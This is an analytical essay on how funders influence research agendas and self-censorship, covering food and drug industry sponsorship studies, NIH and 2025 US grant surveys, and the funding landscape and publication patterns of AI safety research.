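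A companion article, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and Bero, 2017), examined 121 cohort studies, which record what people eat and follow their health over time. Industry-funded studies did not differ significantly from the rest in their topics, and nearly half of all the studies considered highly processed foods. However, only 8.3 percent of the studies, or about ten, disclosed food-industry sponsorship. A sample that small could reveal only a very large difference, so this is weak evidence that sponsors have no effect.

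Because so few articles disclosed industry money, the team then started from the funders. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, describes how they searched the websites of ten large food and drink companies for research projects and traced the resulting publications. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre owned by Mars gave enough detail. Their 37 projects led to 204 publications, of which 40.7 percent dealt with physical activity and 22.1 percent with nutrients. About 10 percent considered highly processed foods, which both companies sell.

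The two companies had different priorities. Of the 24 publications from Mars's projects, 23 dealt with nutrients and one with physical activity. Of the remaining 180, which came from Coca-Cola's projects, 82 (46 percent) dealt with physical activity. Mars can advertise a healthy compound in cocoa, while Coca-Cola benefits if people blame obesity on a lack of exercise. Each company's choices fit what it sells, which would be unlikely if both had simply followed research trends.

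But the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether 46 percent is high for research on obesity and health. It also relied on lists that the companies compiled themselves. In *Coca-Cola*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) instead searched for articles whose authors acknowledged funding from the company. They found 389, more than half of them mainly about energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity. In a narrower sample that matched the lists' criteria, 128 articles acknowledged Coca-Cola's funding but had no author on its lists. The emphasis on exercise therefore does not depend on which projects the company chose to publicise.

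### Coca-Cola's contracts with universities

Coca-Cola has said publicly that the researchers it funds have full control of their studies and that it has no right to prevent publication. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) checked these claims against five agreements with four American and Canadian universities. The agreements came from 87,013 pages that US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, had obtained through freedom of information requests. Ruskin co-directs the group, whose largest listed donor is the Organic Consumers Association, so the critics have interests too, but they put the contracts online for anyone to read.

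The contracts gave the researchers substantial protection. The researchers could reject Coca-Cola's comments on drafts unless the comments concerned confidential information. An agreement with the University of South Carolina's research foundation let the company delay publication for up to 120 days to protect a patent or other proprietary interests. No agreement made the funding depend on the results.

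The same South Carolina agreement allowed Coca-Cola to end the project on 15 days' written notice without giving a reason. An agreement with a research centre at Louisiana State University, for a study of what people drink while exercising in the heat, went further by requiring the researchers to stop immediately and hand over all their work, including anything incomplete, if Coca-Cola ended the study early. They also needed the company's written approval to publish before delivering the final report, although the contract said Coca-Cola would not be approving the content.

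The termination clauses can matter more than the right to publish, because a team that has lost its money and its data may have nothing to publish. Ending a project is also less conspicuous than blocking an article, since there may be no manuscript to dispute. Researchers know about the clause from the day they sign, and if they expect to lose the rest of the grant over an unwelcome result, the clause can influence them even if the company never uses it. Steele and colleagues warn of a possible "chilling effect".

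Steele's team found no evidence that Coca-Cola had suppressed a result. The company did drop an exercise programme at South Carolina, where a researcher complained of hearing nothing for months, but nothing in the emails connects this to unwelcome findings. The University of Cambridge, where Steele works, reported the team's view that "what is important is that the provision exists". The provision did give the company power, but its existence does not show that the researchers felt threatened.

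Termination clauses are also common in commercial contracts, and a funder needs a way out if a team bullies its staff or fails to deliver. But a contract could list those grounds without letting the company leave for no reason. All five agreements predate the formal research principles that Coca-Cola published in 2016. *Coca-Cola contracts could allow it to “quash” unfavourable research findings* (Mahase, 2019) includes the company's reply. Coca-Cola repeated that it had no right to prevent publication, and added that, in line with those principles, it had not independently funded research on health and wellbeing.

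Researchers could sometimes negotiate better terms. John Sievenpiper of the University of Toronto objected to a draft that would have let Coca-Cola approve or reject anything the university said about the grant or the related work. He called this "very restrictive" for a supposedly unrestricted grant, and the company agreed to replace its veto with a mutual duty to consult. Steele and colleagues suspect that Coca-Cola agreed because it already had a relationship with Sievenpiper, in which case a newcomer might have had less success.

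Readers learned none of this from the disclosures. An article from the South Carolina project acknowledged an "unrestricted research grant" from Coca-Cola. Tommy Coggins, who oversaw research compliance at the university, wrote in an email that the studies came under a research agreement and were not unrestricted. In another email, he said that several such agreements gave Coca-Cola a substantial say in how the research was done, but he called this typical of industry contracts and noted that the agreements did not bar publication.

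### Skewed questions and skewed answers

A sponsor can skew which questions get studied even when the answers are accurate. If Coca-Cola funds a careful trial that finds exercise helps people lose weight, the finding may be correct. But if a drug company publishes only the trials that went well, doctors will get a false idea of the drug. Bero told the National Academies workshop about such a case, in which seven of 19 industry trials of gabapentin for nerve pain remained unpublished. Registration and publication rights can prevent such omissions, but they cannot make a company pay for research on sugar.

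Statistics on sponsorship often mix the two problems. Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues (2020), in *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, checked all 1,461 research articles that ten leading nutrition journals published in 2018. Of these, 196 (13.4 percent) disclosed food industry involvement. Among those 196, 55.6 percent reported findings favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7 percent of a random sample of the same size from the same journals without industry involvement.

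Sacks and colleagues did not match the two groups by topic, so the large gap between them could come from different topics rather than biased answers. Suppose 70 percent of the industry articles tested a food or nutrient, compared with 12 percent of the others, and the food did well in 80 percent of the tests in both groups. Then 56 percent of the industry articles and just under 10 percent of the others would be favourable, even though sponsorship had not affected any answer. These figures are invented, and biased answers could produce the same gap. The survey is good evidence that research involving the industry is more useful to the industry, but the survey cannot show why.

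Other comparisons have found much smaller differences in nutrition. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero pooled earlier studies in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016). Akl and Khamis report that, in that analysis, industry-sponsored studies were 31 percent more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor, with a range of uncertainty from 1 percent less likely to 72 percent more likely. The result was not statistically significant, but it does not rule out a large effect. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2 percent more positive findings than others, mainly because of research on grains.

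Defenders of industry funding can fairly cite *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences. It argues that bias is not necessarily greater in studies with food-industry sponsors, except in research on artificially sweetened drinks and weight. It also says that most university contracts with industry let researchers publish whatever they find. Even if both claims are right, they don't address how funders choose which questions to study.

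The evidence of skewed answers is much better in medicine. The funding effect is the statistical link between who sponsors a study and whether its conclusions favour the sponsor. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) measured it for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials.

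Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would. The results on harms were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference with the usual checks for bias, such as whether investigators assigned patients to treatments at random. One explanation is that companies choose easier tests. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is flawless, a doctor cannot learn from it whether a competitor's drug works better. Part of the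 funding effect may therefore come from skewed questions, which checks on a trial's conduct will not detect.

Results that favour the sponsor also have an innocent explanation. A large trial is expensive, so a sensible company runs one only after smaller studies have gone well, and its products should succeed more often than treatments whose value is a complete guess. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone, and in 79 percent of industry-funded trials in which no author worked for industry. These figures are consistent with both explanations, but keeping company staff off the author list evidently does not remove most of the favourable results. Successful trials may attract more citations, so the percentages for all trials could be lower.

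Industry sponsorship does not always go with better results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies that industry had not paid for. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits a finding by Lundh and colleagues that conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies. People who read only the conclusions may therefore think the drugs work better than the data show.

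### What researchers would have studied anyway

To show that companies change a field's agenda, critics need to know what its researchers would have studied without company money. Some would probably have done the same work. Serôdio and colleagues found that the most prolific author of Coca-Cola-funded articles was a former president of the American College of Sports Medicine, who had received about $5.4 million to study energy balance. Someone with that career would have been interested in exercise without Coca-Cola. Researchers and sponsors may seek each other out because they already share interests, so a link between money and topics does not prove that the money changed what anyone chose to study.

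This is a good defence of the researcher's sincerity but a weaker one of the company, whose money can still change what the field publishes, as with industrial selection. Whether it also reduces other research is less clear. In Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, Davis, speaking for *The Journal of Nutrition*, says industry money is necessary because American government support for nutrition research has stagnated for decades. Coca-Cola's grants may have taken no money away from studies of sugar, but a laboratory that spends five years on exercise has less time to study sugar, even if its total budget has grown.

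Public funders also neglected food processing, which is harder for critics to explain. If company money were the main reason obesity trials ignored it, trials with other funding should have examined it much more often, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that nutrients are easier to change and measure in a trial than a whole diet.

Critics reply that companies influence public research as well. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on how companies influence science and found evidence about eight industries, from alcohol to fossil fuels. Besides funding "safe" research, companies had tried to influence the priorities of public bodies and to block funding for studies that might hurt them. Because the review selected publications about corporate influence, it shows what companies have done but not how often they do it or how often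 it works.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* examines a subtler influence. A university that works closely with a drug company might pass on the company's priorities to other universities that have no dealings with it. Researchers at those universities would truthfully tell an interviewer that industry had not affected their agenda. This is a reason for caution about the studies that found no skew from commercial ties, because they relied on interviews, surveys or individual cases, though the studies that found a skew used the same methods.

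The article analyses 95,415 publications from 30 leading biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018, to avoid relying on what researchers notice. Large drug companies, including Roche, Merck and Novartis, were among the 200 institutions whose researchers published most often in these journals. Molecular biology accounted for 40 percent of the most frequent terms, while work on the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics accounted for 1 percent. The article concludes that drug companies help to set the agenda. The companies are clearly part of the network that produces this research, but joint publications do not show who persuaded whom, and academic biologists have their own reasons to favour molecular biology.

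In a review of policies on funding bias, Barbour, Rousseau and colleagues write that studies have "consistently shown" that industry money biases agenda-setting in biomedical research. The evidence supports this for research that companies fund themselves. Companies fund topics that suit their business, and the tobacco and sugar papers show that some did so to deflect blame. It is much less clear that whole fields would have studied something else without industry money. Most of the evidence compares funders at one point in time. Several key studies also share authors, so they are not fully independent of each other.

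A change in funding would be a better test. If Coca-Cola did withdraw from health research after 2016, researchers could track the scientists it had supported and compare them with similar scientists who had never taken its money. If the Coca-Cola group then turned from exercise to diet while the others did not, the company had probably been influencing that group's choice of questions. If both groups carried on as before, the company had more likely paid for work its scientists already wanted to do. A fall in the total amount of exercise research would show that the money had mattered to the field even if nobody changed topic.

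## How often scientists censor themselves

To estimate how often researchers censor themselves, social scientists mostly have to ask them whether they have held back and why. Many surveys have done this, but most asked about colleagues or politicians, and very few asked about funders.

### Scientists whose grants Congress attacked

The most informative study concerns American scientists with grants from the NIH. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The proposal failed in the House by two votes. In October, after Republicans had questioned ten grants at a hearing, a committee staffer sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed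 every grant on it, defended them all and cancelled none.

In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Kempner examined what scientists did after their grants came under attack. Kempner interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 (51 percent) replied.

Fifty-one percent of those who replied said they now kept "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" out of the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most of the scientists assumed that the coalition had found their grants by searching a public database for keywords, so changing the wording made sense, and NIH staff often recommended it. Most considered the changes cosmetic, but some complained that they made important grants harder to find.

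Twenty-four percent went further. Seven percent reframed their studies. One, for example, switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples. The other 17 percent dropped a study or chose not to renew one. Kempner's abstract puts the share who eliminated entire topics at a quarter, but that figure includes those who only reframed their work. The topics they avoided included abortion, condom use and childhood sexual abuse.

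Four people changed their careers. Two switched from jobs where their salaries depended on winning grants to research jobs with guaranteed pay, one moved abroad, and one quit academic research. About a tenth of the respondents reacted with pride and became more committed to finishing and publicising their research, but Kempner found that they censored themselves too.

The scientists were more worried about their field than about themselves. While 55 percent thought the political climate had made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34 percent thought the controversy had hurt their own chances. Kempner argues that they expected self-censorship to protect them. A quarter said they were now more likely to seek money elsewhere, but all except eight had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they said only federal grants could pay for projects as large as theirs.

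The study has two strengths that most surveys lack. Kempner asked about a specific event and counted only changes that people blamed on it, so the figures exclude the routine tailoring of proposals to a funder's priorities. And because the NIH cancelled nothing, the scientists were reacting to a threat rather than a loss of money.

The study had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list, and respondents were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier. Some may have blamed the controversy for dropping a study they would have dropped anyway, and Kempner says the study cannot establish cause. The people who did not reply may also have differed from those who did. Three scientists refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were keen to talk. The 17 percent who dropped studies were about 14 people. If none of the 80 scientists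 who did not reply had dropped one, the true rate was 9 percent, and if all of them had, it was 58 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but 17 percent is an imprecise estimate.

### Learning what to avoid

Before the NIH controversy, Kempner had interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities, in fields from microbiology to sociology. She asked them about "forbidden knowledge", which the team defined as knowledge too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce. When the first results appeared in *Science* in 2005, CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research, and that even more felt constrained by unspoken rules. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, 42 percent said their own work had been a target of public censure.

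In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) report that the constraint researchers mentioned most often was the mere anticipation of a sanction, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions would predict. The researchers had learned what to avoid largely from stories about colleagues. One drug and alcohol researcher described a colleague who had studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. After a state council found out that the state was paying for the study, the colleague lost the funding and then left the field. The researcher considered the question "unwise to study" in the United States.

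The same researchers strongly supported open inquiry in principle, and 37 of the 41 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clash with social norms. Asking scientists whether they approve of censorship is therefore a poor way to find out whether they practise it. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers learn to avoid topics, but not of how many do, because Kempner's team deliberately chose several fields with sensitive subjects and told people what the study was about. Only 43 percent of the 95 people approached took part, which also limits what the interviews show about numbers.

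### Fear of colleagues, the public and funders

Scientists often censor themselves for reasons unrelated to money. Clark and colleagues (2023) argue that scientists censor themselves and each other mainly to protect their own reputations, keep colleagues out of trouble and prevent harm to vulnerable groups. A supervisor who steers a student away from a controversial topic may be trying to save the student's career. In a 2024 interview with Social Science Space, *A Behavioral Scientist’s Take on the Dangers of Self-Censorship in Science*, Cory Clark said that scientists depend on their peers' good opinion for almost everything they want, including publication, jobs and promotion.

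The 2023 article also collects figures from earlier surveys. In a national survey of American faculty, 34 percent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 91 percent were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings or presentations, or on social media. The 91 percent figure is high partly because the question covers almost everything an academic says in public, and a little tact at a meeting may count. In New Zealand, 26 percent of academics said they were not free to do the research of their choice, which could include both people who feared their colleagues and people who could not get funding.

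None of these figures measures fear of funders, though a later survey comes slightly closer. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 professors and received answers from 470. The professors rated, from 0 to 100, their risk of various consequences if they openly shared their views on ten controversial claims, such as that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. The average was 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by peers, 45 for bias that damages a career and 18 for being fired.

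The survey listed grants as only one example of career damage, along with publishing, promotion, awards and speaking invitations, so the score of 45 does not measure how much psychologists fear funders. The scores are also averages of perceived risk, not percentages of people. The questions were about voicing a belief rather than deciding what to study, and a professor might keep quiet about a belief at a conference and still run an experiment on it.

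Fear of colleagues and fear of funders can overlap, because public agencies often ask other scientists to review grant applications. But if the packaging company's managers choose its grantees, the chemist's two fears are separate, because colleagues might admire a study of contaminants that would annoy the company.

These fears may also be exaggerated. *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think* (2025) argues that far more American academics censor themselves than are censored by others, and that this is often irrational because academia rewards intellectual risk-taking in the long run. If so, many researchers are misjudging how others would react, as Bachrach and Baratz thought people sometimes do. But punishments may also be rare because researchers, like Friedrich's officials, avoid trouble. And rewards that come on average over a whole career do little for a researcher whose salary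 depends on next year's renewal.

### American surveys since 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled research grants on a scale unprecedented in the United States. The NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) together cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants, although courts and others later reversed some of these decisions. In several surveys since then, researchers have reported how they reacted to this and other political pressure.

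Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, surveyed political scientists for *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* (2025). For *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, Ithaka S+R asked researchers in all fields about state laws, many of which restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender. Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson reported the third survey, of Arizona State University's SciOPS panel of scientists, in Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.

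| Survey | Respondents | Reason given in the question | Avoided or abandoned a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch | 760 political scientists | The situation on campus or the broader political environment | 20% |
| Ithaka S+R | 4,003 researchers in many fields | Changes in state law or policy over the past five years | 20% |
| SciOPS | 280 scientists at 131 universities | Concern since January 2025 about consequences for their work or career | More than a third |

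The two 20 percent figures match only by coincidence, since the questions concern different threats. Bright Line Watch also found that people held back much more often in other kinds of expression than in research. A third avoided some topics in class, and 55 percent held back in public communication such as social media posts. In all, 61 percent held back in at least one setting. Of these, 64 percent cited harassment as a reason and 48 percent cited professional consequences, such as losing a job or a promotion. Respondents could not choose loss of funding as a reason and were not asked about their motives for research separately, so the results don't show how many of the 20 percent were worried about a grant.

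Some researchers have certainly censored themselves. Science's *Trump's 'fear factor'* (2025) describes how Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist at George Washington University, started a programme to advise scientists and journalists facing harassment but announced it quietly because publicity might put its funding at risk.

In Ithaka S+R's survey, 29 percent of researchers in the 21 states with restrictive laws had avoided a topic because of state law or policy. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely to have done so than social scientists, and mathematicians were less likely. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if people were reacting to the laws and not just expressing general unhappiness. But some people in other states probably blamed state policy too, because otherwise about 69 percent of all respondents would have to work in those 21 states, which seems unlikely.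 They may have moved, or had other policies in mind.

SciOPS found that 55 percent of scientists had edited keywords in their proposals, close to the 51 percent in Kempner's study. Almost half had reframed research topics, and the share who had abandoned plans was about twice Kempner's 17 percent. More scientists may have abandoned plans because the threat was more serious, since the NIH cancelled thousands of grants in 2025 and none in 2003. But the studies also differ in their populations and questions, so the comparison cannot establish that the cancellations explain the difference.

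Some of the behaviour recorded in the 2025 surveys may have been a response to explicit rules rather than anticipatory self-censorship. The Trump administration openly required new federal grants to fit its campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. A researcher who drops a topic because the government has said it won't fund it is following an instruction or avoiding a futile application. The survey results don't separate this researcher from one who drops a permitted topic out of fear.

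Counting words in grants avoids relying on what people admit, but it cannot distinguish research that scientists dropped from research they renamed. The news outlet Grist found that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in their titles or abstracts fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025 (Government Executive, 2026). According to Ithaka S+R, the NIH and NSF awarded roughly 25 percent fewer new grants than usual in 2025. A cut of that size would have left about 670 climate grants, so the overall decline cannot explain most of the drop. The rest may be because officials rejected climate research, or because scientists dropped or renamed it. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose, and Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, said he had started using terms like "weather extremes" in proposals. Kempner had the same difficulty with research on sex, because a keyword search could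 not show whether there was less of it once scientists had removed the sensitive words.

### Researchers who report pressure from funders

A few surveys measure pressure from funders rather than self-censorship, so their figures belong in a separate category. A researcher who refuses a funder's demand to change a conclusion would count as pressured, despite not having self-censored. If the researcher instead expects the demand and softens the conclusion in advance, there will be no pressure to report.

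McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Half replied, and 18 percent of the 98 who answered the questions about funders reported at least one of seven kinds of interference in their trial. The most common, at 9 percent, was a funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published. Others included requests to alter conclusions and delays until a more convenient time, such as after an election.

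McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the rate would be 9 percent if none of the non-respondents had experienced interference, and 59 percent if all of them had. They believe 18 percent is too low, partly because they found researchers through published trials and so missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely. But the definition is broad, because "reluctance" could mean a veto or an email expressing disappointment, and the survey did not distinguish between them.

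Nobody whose trial had only industry or only philanthropic funding reported interference, but the percentages in the article suggest that there were only about half a dozen such trials. That is too few to show that these funders behave better. Even if the true rate among them were also 18 percent, six trials would produce no reports about 30 percent of the time.

McCrabb and colleagues also cite three earlier surveys:

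- In Australia in 2006, 21 percent of public health researchers said that a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years. The response rate was 46 percent.
- Among Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34 percent of those in government, 30 percent of those in industry and 5 percent of those in universities reported suppression, mainly of internal communication and contact with the media.
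- In Canada, 24 percent of federal government scientists said that someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report in the previous five years, and 37 percent said they had been unable to answer media enquiries within their expertise because others prevented it.

Only the first of these is about funders in the usual sense. The Canadian scientists and some of the ecologists worked for the government, and an employer has more control over its staff than a funder has over a university researcher. The low figure for ecologists at universities fits this explanation, though they may also have worked on less sensitive subjects.

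### Who answers, what they count and what they admit

Only 2.98 percent of the people Ithaka S+R contacted responded to its survey. This would not bias the result if respondents were typical, but people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. If 10 percent of all researchers had avoided a topic and were 2.25 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 20 percent of respondents, the figure Ithaka found. Fear could bias the result in the other direction. If a third of researchers had avoided a topic but were half as likely to reply, they would also make up 20 percent. Collecting more replies in the same way would not distinguish between these possibilities. Checking respondents' age, sex or rank, as in the survey of psychologists, helps only if self-censorship is correlated with those characteristics.

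Survey questions could be less vague if they specified the funder, a period and an act, such as dropping a planned study in the past two years. But even a perfect survey of this kind would count people rather than ideas, so a researcher who gave up one weak idea would count the same as one who gave up ten good ones. Surveys of current academics also miss people who have left academia, and Kempner's covered only scientists who had already won NIH grants.

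Researchers may not admit to self-censorship even in an anonymous survey, and a list experiment can help with this. Suppose 500 researchers take part. Half of them, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a grant application last year", and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I dropped a research idea because a funder might have disliked it". If the first group reports 2.1 true statements on average and the second group 2.4, the difference is 0.3, so about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the fifth statement.

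The first 250 people report a total of 525 true statements, and the second 250 report 600. Because people were assigned to the groups by chance, the four harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. The 75 extra statements therefore come from the fifth item, which means it is true of 30 percent of the second group. No researcher has told anyone whether they dropped an idea. If only 20 percent of similar researchers admitted it when asked directly, the gap of ten percentage points would suggest that some people had been hiding it.

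This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how much they vary, is about one statement, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 48 percent. Asking all 500 people directly would give a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them. And a list experiment cannot detect self-censorship among people who ignore the survey or do not realise that they have censored themselves.

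### What carries over to private and philanthropic grants

None of these surveys provides a usable rate of self-censorship among researchers who depend on companies or foundations. The Bright Line Watch and Ithaka S+R figures are the least applicable, because they concern national politics, state laws and, for some respondents, the risk of deportation, and a foundation cannot prosecute or deport its grantees. The SciOPS figures come from a year when the largest funder of American academic research was cancelling thousands of grants, and few private grantees have faced anything similar.

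Researchers can fear their colleagues whoever pays for the research. The psychologists' scores are therefore a reminder that privately funded researchers may be holding back for reasons unrelated to their funder. A survey that measures only whether they censor themselves will also count those cases.

Kempner's percentages do not carry over to foundation grantees either, because the threat came from politicians and the funder, the NIH, took the scientists' side. A foundation's grantees have no congressional vote to fear, but if they displease the foundation itself, they may have no one to defend them publicly as the NIH did. The scientists' behaviour is more likely to carry over than the percentages. They changed their wording first and their topics less often, and nearly all of them went back to the same funder because nobody else could pay for work on that scale. Researchers in a field with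 one dominant foundation have the same reason to go back, while those with several possible funders can more easily risk offending one.

McCrabb and colleagues asked the most relevant questions, but their figure of 18 percent comes almost entirely from trials with at least some government money. The 30 percent figure for ecologists in industry covers industry employees, not academics with company grants. To measure self-censorship under private funders, someone would need to ask current grantees, former grantees and rejected applicants about specific decisions, and compare people who rely on one funder with people who have several. A list experiment would suit the subject, but even a rough estimate requires several hundred respondents, who might be hard to find in a small field such as AI safety.

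## Which AI safety questions get funded

AI safety has fewer large funders than medicine, so each has more influence over which questions researchers can afford to study. AI companies employ many of the researchers. Much of the money for research outside these companies comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

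Most of this money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, over twice the 2024 amount, but that total covers all its causes, including global health.

*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists other sources of money, including employees of AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. More such money may be coming. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic had done so by late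 November 2026.

Many funders of AI safety have a financial stake in AI companies, which could affect their choices in either direction. A shareholder might avoid funding research that makes the company's products look dangerous, or might fund safety research to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company.

Governments also make grants. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from early 2025, pointed applicants to three programmes of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The *ai safety funder bulletin* notes that some of Coefficient Giving's grants are not public. This is partly why outsiders cannot fully break down the field's spending by topic, though they can count published papers more easily.

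### Five companies and six universities

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

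To find the safety and reliability research, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which eliminated about half of the papers. A language model then filtered out about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178. A model also sorted these into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share of the authors.

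Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety as a whole. But their safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of it on models before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all 9,439 papers for words related to eight areas where AI products could do serious harm. They found such words in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The overall difference is small, but the areas vary a lot. The table, calculated from the team's counts, shows how many of every 1,000 company papers and every 1,000 university papers were on each area.

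| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies published much less than universities on medical settings and misinformation, but twice as much on false statements and errors, which customers notice and complain about. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion. Neither published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers. These rates are rough because some are based on very few papers, such as the companies' nine on medical settings.

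The keywords are also crude. The medical search looked for "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss a study of chatbots that give patients dangerous advice if the abstract used none of those words. It would count a paper on summarising hospital records even if it had nothing to do with risk. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers were also safety and reliability research. The search therefore measured how often researchers mention a setting, which is a poor measure of how often they study its dangers.

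Another problem affects only the companies. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which are companies' reports on the tests they ran on a new model, and they could not count research that companies did not publish. A company may know a lot about how its chatbot persuades people without having published a paper on it, which leaves the public without the answer.

Universities are an imperfect baseline for judging the companies. Several of these universities have medical schools, so they would write more about hospitals whoever paid for the work. They also lack the companies' records of how people use AI products, and may avoid questions about released products that they cannot answer without those records. If so, the small gap between 4 and 6 percent understates how much the companies' control of data affects research. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers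 regulated access to these records.

### Company money in university research

University research is also a poor baseline if companies influence it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 27.65 percent had at least one author affiliated with a company, and the share peaked at 36 percent in 2022. Only 2.68 percent of all the papers had exclusively company authors. Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. They note that the field's main association did not require authors at its conferences to declare such conflicts.

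Direct funding appears to be less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the funders acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are lower bounds because some authors do not acknowledge their funders. From 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers, five times as many as industry did.

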